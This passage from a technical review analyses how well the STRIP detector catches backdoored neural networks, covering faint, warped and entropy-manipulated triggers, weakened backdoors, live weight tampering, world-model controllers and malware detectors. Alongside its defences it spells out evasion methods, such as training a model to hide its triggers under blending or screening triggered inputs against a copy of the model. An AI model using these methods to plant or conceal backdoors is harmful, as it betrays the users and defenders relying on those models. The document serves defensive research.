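To measure the effect, they estimated how far they could alter a trigger before it stopped working and converted this into an exclusivity score. A score of 0% means that almost any alteration still activates the backdoor, and 100% means that only the original does. For a six-by-six patch of random pixels on CIFAR-10, the score rose from 0% to between 84% and 87%, while the attack success rate stayed at about 100%. For a faint Hello Kitty picture spread over the whole image, the score rose only from 1% to between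 16% and 20%.

STRIP clearly separated 1,000 clean images from 1,000 images with the ordinary patch. With the BELT versions of the backdoor, the two groups overlapped substantially. Qiu and colleagues show the distributions but give no error rates, and they report this test only for the patch. They attribute the overlap to blending, which alters the trigger so that the model no longer responds to it. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) reports a similar overlap for triggers that degrade quickly under perturbation.

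A different perturbation might detect these backdoors better. When Qiu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the images, the attack success rate fell from 99.98% to 90.54%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 94.85% to 69.79%. Because the trigger survived the noise better than the ordinary features did, a version of STRIP that adds mild noise could work. However, a trigger that fails on about a tenth of noisy images leaves less room for error than one that survives nearly every blend. An attacker who expected noise could also include noisy triggers among the correctly labelled images, or go further and train the model specifically to pass STRIP.

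### What a defender can still do

Gao and colleagues suggest examining the lowest-entropy inputs offline. If STRIP is already running, this needs no extra computation because the scores already exist. A reviewer only has to notice misclassifications, such as a stop sign labelled as a speed-limit sign, and doesn't have to recognise the trigger. If several of these inputs come from one particular class and are given the same wrong label, a source-specific backdoor is a plausible explanation.

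The number of clean inputs a defender would have to examine depends on how much STRIP's scores for clean and triggered inputs overlap. Suppose 10 of 10,000 inputs are triggered. At Tang and colleagues' false-positive rate for CIFAR-10, catching 95% of the triggered inputs would also flag about 2,160 clean ones. That is too many for a person to check every day, but the defender could pass the flagged inputs to a slower automatic detector, which would then process only just over a fifth of the traffic. At the GTSRB rate, STRIP would flag about 7,500 clean inputs and so reduce the work by only about a quarter.

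A defender who knows which class would be most dangerous to misclassify can run a second version of STRIP for that source class. To protect stop signs, for example, they would blend each input only with stop signs and set a new threshold for those scores. They can ignore low scores for inputs that the model classifies as stop signs, because an attack on a stop sign has failed if the model still classifies it correctly. This exception could help a good deal on CIFAR-10, where about a tenth of clean images belong to the source class. Those images would probably score low when blended with others from their class, so they may account for most of the 11.3% that STRIP flagged in Tang and colleagues' test. The exception would help much less on GTSRB, where one class in 43 can't account for an FRR of 54.2%.

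Adding another detector helps only if it doesn't also depend on the trigger working on any class. SentiNet does depend on this, because it finds the part of an image that most influences the prediction, pastes it onto clean images and checks whether their labels change. Against source-specific triggers, it flagged 82.6% of clean traffic signs and 85.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images when it detected 95% of triggered ones.

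Tang and colleagues' own detector, SCAn, looks for a mixture of two kinds of image within one predicted class. It uses each image's representation, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer, and assumes that this is a sum:

representation = class identity + variation

The identity is the same for every image in a class. The variation covers things like lighting and pose, and SCAn assumes that it follows the same distribution in every class. The detector then works as follows:

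1. Estimate the usual variation from clean images.
2. For each predicted class, fit one model with a single identity and another with two identities.
3. Compute how much better the second model fits, using a likelihood ratio.
4. Compare that value with the values for the other classes, and report the class if it stands out.

If a backdoor makes a model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs, the "speed limit" class contains two groups of images. Their representations may overlap too much for simple clustering to separate, but knowing how images within a class usually vary makes the second group easier to find. At run time, SCAn adds each new input to its predicted class and repeats the comparison. It flags the input if the class stands out from the others and the input falls in the group with fewer clean images.

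While detecting 95% of images with source-specific triggers, SCAn flagged 0.32% of clean images on GTSRB and 0.47% on CIFAR-10. Unlike STRIP, it needs access to the network's internal representations, and Tang and colleagues gave it 1,000 clean images. They also estimate that it must process about 50 triggered images before it works reliably. This may be acceptable for a service that expects repeated attacks, but it makes SCAn little use for protecting a door that an attacker needs to open only once.

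SCAn can also miss selective triggers. When Ma, Qiu and colleagues used it to check training data for backdoors that depend on a harmless feature, it missed between 62% and 90% of the poisoned datasets. They suggest that SCAn treats the features their backdoor depends on, a smile or an open mouth, as normal variation.

They recommend a different precaution for users who outsource training, which is to get models from several independent suppliers and compare their predictions. A trigger planted by one supplier should have no effect on the others' models, so an input on which the models disagree is suspicious, whatever conditions the trigger depends on. Users must pay to train several models and run all of them for every prediction, and the method fails if the suppliers collude. It could also fail if the suppliers all train on the same poisoned data, since they might all unknowingly plant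 the same backdoor.

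## Weak triggers and models trained to pass the test

A trigger can work on inputs of every class and still get past STRIP. It may be so faint or small that blending erases it, or the attacker may have trained the model to treat blended inputs differently. Such training sometimes shows in the scores of clean inputs, but a faint trigger usually doesn't.

### Transparent triggers

Gao and colleagues trained five CIFAR-10 models with the same small trigger patch at different levels of transparency. An attacker could print such a trigger on partly transparent plastic. The table shows the results at a false rejection rate (FRR) of 0.5%.

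| Transparency | Attack success rate | Lowest clean score (bits) | Highest triggered score (bits) | Threshold (bits) | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0.0235 | 4.31 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.100 | 0% |
| 60% | 100% | 0.0314 | 3.04 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.146 | 0% |
| 70% | 100% | 0.0323 | 0.0167 | 0.155 | 0% |
| 80% | 100% | 0.0040 | 0.0172 | 0.153 | 0% |
| 90% | 99.93% | 0.0647 | 0.6218 | 0.225 | 0.10% |

At 90% transparency, a white trigger pixel on a black background is only about 26 out of 255 brightness levels above its surroundings, and half-and-half blending reduces this to 13. The trigger still worked in nearly every image, probably because the model was trained on the faint version and had learned to respond to a small contrast.

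If the team again tested 2,000 images, a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 0.10% means that STRIP missed two. The attack success rate implies that the trigger would have failed on one or two images in 2,000 even without blending, so failed triggers may explain both misses. Gao and colleagues conclude that an attacker who tries to avoid detection gives up some attack success. In this experiment, the attacker gave up 0.07 percentage points and gained almost nothing, so the result hardly tests that claim.

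The faintest trigger was the hardest to detect, but a defender judging by clean data would have thought the model with that trigger the safest, because it had the highest threshold and the highest minimum clean score of the five. Each row comes from a single trained model. The triggered scores were lower at 60% transparency than at 50%, which suggests that chance differences between training runs also matter.

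The 0.10% figure does not hold for all faint triggers. In the second team's measurements described earlier, STRIP caught only 74% of traffic signs with a trigger of intensity 0.2, nominally twice as strong as the trigger behind the 0.10% figure.

### A trigger of four pixels

The public LeNet model from the Neural Cleanse team has an opaque trigger that covers only four pixels. STRIP missed 7.30% of the triggered inputs at an FRR of 3%, although the attack success rate was 97.44%. When blending spoils part of a trigger, enough of a larger patch may remain for the model to recognise it, but little remains of a four-pixel square.

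Raising the FRR to 5% helped little, so most of the missed inputs must have scored well above the threshold. Blending probably broke the trigger in many of their blended copies. If so, blending weights that preserve more of the input would help more than a higher threshold.

### Warped and input-dependent triggers

Some triggers have no fixed pattern. WaNet slightly warps the whole image, and LIRA uses a second network to compute a faint pattern for each image. Both can work on images of any class, so STRIP could in principle detect them if the trigger still works after blending.

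A warp shows only where the picture has edges or texture, since warping a plain area changes nothing. Blending halves the contrast of the warped edges and overlays unwarped edges from another picture, so the model has to recognise the warp in a mixture of both.

With an input-dependent trigger, blending fades the pattern and also changes the picture the attacker computed it for. The trigger will fail in most blended copies if the model responds only when the pattern matches the picture. It may still work if the model has learned something that all the patterns share.

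*Low-ASR Backdoors* tests WaNet and LIRA with a different detector, DeBackdoor, which searches for a trigger that sends inputs to one class. DeBackdoor detected the ordinary versions of both attacks on all three image datasets but missed deliberately weakened ones. These results don't carry over to STRIP, which doesn't need to reconstruct a trigger. The tests on fake-face detectors described earlier are more relevant because those triggers also changed the picture itself, and the scores of triggered inputs largely overlapped with those of clean ones. STRIP therefore can't be relied on to detect a warp.

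### Making every blended copy uncertain

An attacker who knows about STRIP can raise the entropy score of triggered images by training the model to be uncertain about blended copies of them, while still assigning unblended triggered images to the target class. Gao and colleagues call this entropy manipulation.

They tried this on CIFAR-10 with the large trigger from their main experiments. The attack success rate was 99.95%, compared with 100% for the ordinary backdoor, and clean accuracy fell only from 87.34% to 86.61%. Clean and triggered inputs had similar score distributions, so STRIP could no longer distinguish them.

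However, the scores for clean inputs had changed as well. They were always above 3.0 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes. Presumably the model had learned to give uncertain predictions for blended pictures, with or without the trigger. The table compares this model with Gao and colleagues' ordinary backdoored models.

| Model | Mean clean score (bits) | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
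| MNIST, square trigger | 0.196 | 6% |
| GTSRB, small trigger | 0.53 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0.97 | 29% |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 1.11 | 33% |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger, manipulated | above 3.0 | above 90% |

A score of 3 bits corresponds to an even split among eight classes, far more than you would normally expect from a blend of two images. Some ordinary training methods also blend images, but they typically divide the label between the two images' classes, which would push the entropy towards 1 bit at most.

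The defender has to look at the scores to notice this, because setting a threshold works as usual. If every clean score is above 3.0, the threshold for an FRR of 1% will also be above 3.0, and STRIP will flag about 1% of clean inputs as planned. A defender who recalibrates automatically could add a rule to stop if the mean clean score is above half the maximum. This rule would have caught the manipulated model and passed the other four, though it might be too strict for some clean models.

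Gao and colleagues also note that the manipulated model's scores on clean inputs no longer followed a normal distribution, and they saw the same abnormal behaviour on GTSRB. The shape of the distribution is a weaker sign of manipulation than the level of the scores, because their speech-command model's scores didn't fit a normal curve well either, even though nobody had manipulated that model's entropy.

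### Copying the scores of an untampered model

An attacker can avoid this sign by keeping the clean scores normal. Costales, Mao and colleagues did this in *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), where the attacker has broken into a computer and changes some of a running model's weights in memory. They chose the new weights so that blended copies of both clean and triggered images kept roughly the same average entropy and spread as in the untampered model.

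| MNIST model | Clean accuracy | Triggered digits assigned to the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Untampered | 99.24% | 8.93% |
| Backdoored, entropy not matched | 99.12% | 99.97% |
| Backdoored, entropy matched | 97.36% | 95.16% |

(The last column includes digits that already belonged to the target class, which is why the untampered model doesn't score zero. Without them, the attack success rate of the last model would be about 94.7%.)

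Matching the entropy tripled the error rate on clean digits, from 0.88% to 2.64%, and made the trigger fail about once in 20 attempts. Many attackers would accept those losses. Costales and colleagues tested the matching only on MNIST, and the loss of accuracy could be quite different on a harder task. They also show overlapping distributions but don't give STRIP's error rates.

A defender who has tested the original model can easily notice the loss of accuracy. On 2,000 labelled digits, the expected number of errors would rise from about 15 to about 53. But someone who buys a model that is already backdoored has no earlier accuracy figure for comparison, and 97.36% may look acceptable.

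To detect an attack on a running model, the defender can also compare the weights in memory with a trusted copy of the model file. An intruder who can change those weights could also alter the STRIP program or its threshold, so it is best to run this comparison from another machine.

### Does a weak backdoor defeat the attacker's purpose?

Gao and colleagues argue that backdoors are easier for STRIP to detect the more reliably they work, so evading the test means giving up reliability, the main advantage of a backdoor. They write that an attacker who accepts a lower success rate might do better with a universal adversarial patch. This is a pattern that fools an untampered model on many inputs, so the attacker doesn't have to interfere with the training.

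Riaz and Yu dispute this in *Low-ASR Backdoors*. In their scenario, the attacker supplies the model, weakens the backdoor on purpose and keeps a copy. The attacker can try many triggered inputs on the copy and send the deployed system only one that works. If the trigger works on 5% of inputs, finding one takes 20 attempts on average, and the defender sees none of the failures. The attack success rate would then measure how long the attacker has to search, and the input they submit would almost always work.

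Riaz and Yu tested STRIP on models with ordinary and weakened backdoors. With an ordinary backdoor, triggered inputs had low entropy and were clearly separate from clean ones, but the two groups overlapped substantially when the backdoor was weakened.

This test isn't enough to support the argument, because Riaz and Yu plot the scores of triggered inputs without saying whether these reached the target class, and they don't run STRIP on inputs the attacker has picked in advance. Suppose the trigger works on 100 of 1,000 inputs. The other 900 behave like clean inputs before any blending, so they should also score like clean inputs. Even if STRIP caught all 100 successful attacks, the plot would show a large overlap between clean and triggered scores, and the raw FAR would be about 90%, although the effective FAR would be zero.

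Some indirect evidence supports them. They report that the triggered inputs no longer formed a separate group at low entropy, whereas 100 detectable inputs in 1,000 should have formed a small one. They also found that weakened triggers quickly stopped working as the disturbance grew stronger. A trigger that only just succeeds at full strength will probably fail when blending fades it, so STRIP may well miss many of the triggered inputs that work. A direct test would only require leaving out the triggered inputs that miss the target class.

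An attacker with a copy of the model can also run STRIP on it and keep only the inputs that reach the target class and pass. This could work even if the backdoor is strong. With the shallow CIFAR-10 network that Gao and colleagues tested, STRIP missed 0.6% of triggered images at an FRR of 1%. If four in ten of the missed images were successful attacks, as in the small sample they examined, about one triggered image in 400 would reach the target class and pass. Testing a few hundred images on the attacker's own computer takes little computation.

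Such images may be much rarer with a deeper network. In the eight-layer network with the same trigger, every triggered input scored far below the threshold. Weakening the backdoor could therefore help an attacker find suitable inputs in a model where STRIP would otherwise catch nearly every triggered input.

The dispute depends largely on how much control the attacker has over the input. An attacker who uploads a file can choose the exact image the model receives, but one who puts a sticker on a stop sign can't control the lighting or the camera's distance and angle, and so needs a trigger that works under most conditions. Gao and colleagues' argument is fairly convincing for the sticker but much less so for the upload.

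Their suggestion that the attacker could use an adversarial patch is also questionable. Riaz and Yu found that pushing a clean input into the target class took about 30 optimisation steps, while a triggered input on which the weakened backdoor had failed took about two. Reducing the images' colour depth and blurring them undid 80% of the ordinary adversarial attacks but almost none of the backdoor attacks. A weak backdoor may therefore make attacks easier to compute and harder to undo than ordinary adversarial examples. But Riaz and Yu computed the changes separately for each image, so their results don't show how well a universal patch would work.

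### Controllers built on a world model

*When the World Lies*, the world-model study mentioned earlier, shows that the result can depend on where in the system the defender measures agreement. The world model turns each camera image into an internal representation, then makes the predictions that a controller relies on. The attacker supplies only the world model, and the user adds a controller and runs it on clean data. When the trigger appears in the image, the controller tends to choose the attacker's action.

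A controller returns an action instead of class probabilities, so the researchers replaced the entropy score. They blended each image half-and-half with each of eight clean images, ran the controller on each blend, and measured how closely the eight actions agreed. STRIP's entropy formula does not measure agreement between blends.

| What the score compares | AUC, patch trigger | AUC, additive trigger |
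|---|---|---|
| The chosen actions | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| The internal representations | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The additive trigger slightly changes pixels across the whole image. Its effect had faded by the time the controller chose an action but was still clear in the internal representation, because this backdoor moves every triggered image to nearly the same point there.

Comparing representations also takes much less computation than comparing actions. To compare actions, the system has to finish planning for the original image and all eight blends at every step, which the researchers consider impractical for real-time control. Comparing representations only requires running the first part of the model, but the defender must be able to read the model's internal values, which STRIP normally doesn't require.

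The researchers then built a backdoor fragile to blending. They trained the model to represent blended triggered images like clean ones, while leaving the unblended trigger active. The AUC for representations fell from 1.00 to 0.49, which is no better than guessing. The trigger still took over the controller in 96% of triggered episodes, and performance on clean tasks did not suffer.

This is a more serious problem for the defender than the manipulated CIFAR-10 model. That model was uncertain about every blend, which showed in the clean scores. A model that treats blended triggered images like clean ones can respond to clean images as usual.

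If a trigger is too faint, the backdoor can impair the model's performance on clean inputs. When the additive trigger could change each pixel by up to 32 brightness levels out of 255, the controller completed 80.7% of clean tasks, about the same as with an untampered model (81%). With a limit of 8 levels, it completed only 45% on average, and the results varied greatly between training runs, apparently because the model could no longer tell triggered images from clean ones. A defender would probably notice this drop in a performance test.

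Even with perfect detection, the defender needs a safe fallback action, because a controller must do something at every step, while a classification service can reject a flagged image. Comparing the world model's prediction with the next camera image might also reveal the attack, but only after the controller has taken the first bad action.

### Malware detectors

*RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor in malware detectors whose operators regularly update them with newly collected programs. The attacker contributes harmless programs that contain a trigger in the file header. After the update, the detector classifies malware as harmless if it contains the same trigger. The labels of the contributed programs are correct, so checking labels would not expose them. Xin and colleagues report that representative defences gave only limited protection.

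This trigger is always in the same place and isn't faint, but STRIP would need a suitable way to disturb a program file. A program's bytes are codes, so averaging two gives an unrelated code, unlike averaging two brightness values. The defender could replace parts of the file instead, as with words in a text. If the replaced parts include the header, the trigger disappears. If the defender always leaves the header intact, STRIP might catch this trigger but miss one placed elsewhere.

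Like the film review task, this task has only two classes, so the replacement parts should again come from the opposite class. If the detector classifies a program as harmless, the parts should come from malware.

### What a defender can check with clean data

Besides checking the accuracy and the level of the clean scores, a defender can vary the blending and see how the scores change. As the weight shifts from the input to the clean image, the mean clean score should rise from near zero, then fall. An attacker who trained the model against one blending strength may have left a sudden jump at that strength. The defender can also blend in images from an unrelated collection. This hardly changed the threshold for Gao and colleagues' traffic-sign model, so a large change would be worth investigating. Neither they nor Costales and colleagues report trying these checks on their manipulated models.

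Changing the blending may also restore detection, because an attacker who trains a model to pass STRIP has to guess how the defender will disturb the inputs. It therefore makes sense for the defender to keep the blending images and weights secret, and sometimes to repeat the test with different ones and a new threshold.

Defenders can also compare a suspect model with models known to be clean, but this is unreliable. *When the World Lies* compared how accurately four backdoored world models and seven clean ones predicted clean data. Only one backdoored model clearly stood out, while the other three fell within the normal range on every measure. The method is also impractical, since few people who download a model could train seven clean versions of it.

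The same researchers tried a search for hidden triggers that also uses only clean images. It looks for a small change that gives many different images nearly the same representation. The search separated backdoored from clean models when the researchers specified which representation the attacker had chosen. Without that information, which a real defender wouldn't have, the scores were 0.66 to 0.95 for backdoored models and 0.28 to 0.95 for clean ones, so no threshold could separate them reliably.

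None of these checks can put an upper limit on the FAR. Two models could give identical outputs for every clean image and every blend of clean images, yet respond differently to triggered inputs. The defender would calculate the same threshold for both models, even though STRIP might catch every triggered input in one and none in the other.

A defender who can train models can learn a little more by planting harmless test backdoors, like the one suggested earlier for text. Trying triggers of several sizes and transparencies would show roughly where STRIP starts to miss them with the chosen weights and number of copies. An attacker who trained the model to pass STRIP's test could still evade detection better than these test backdoors do.
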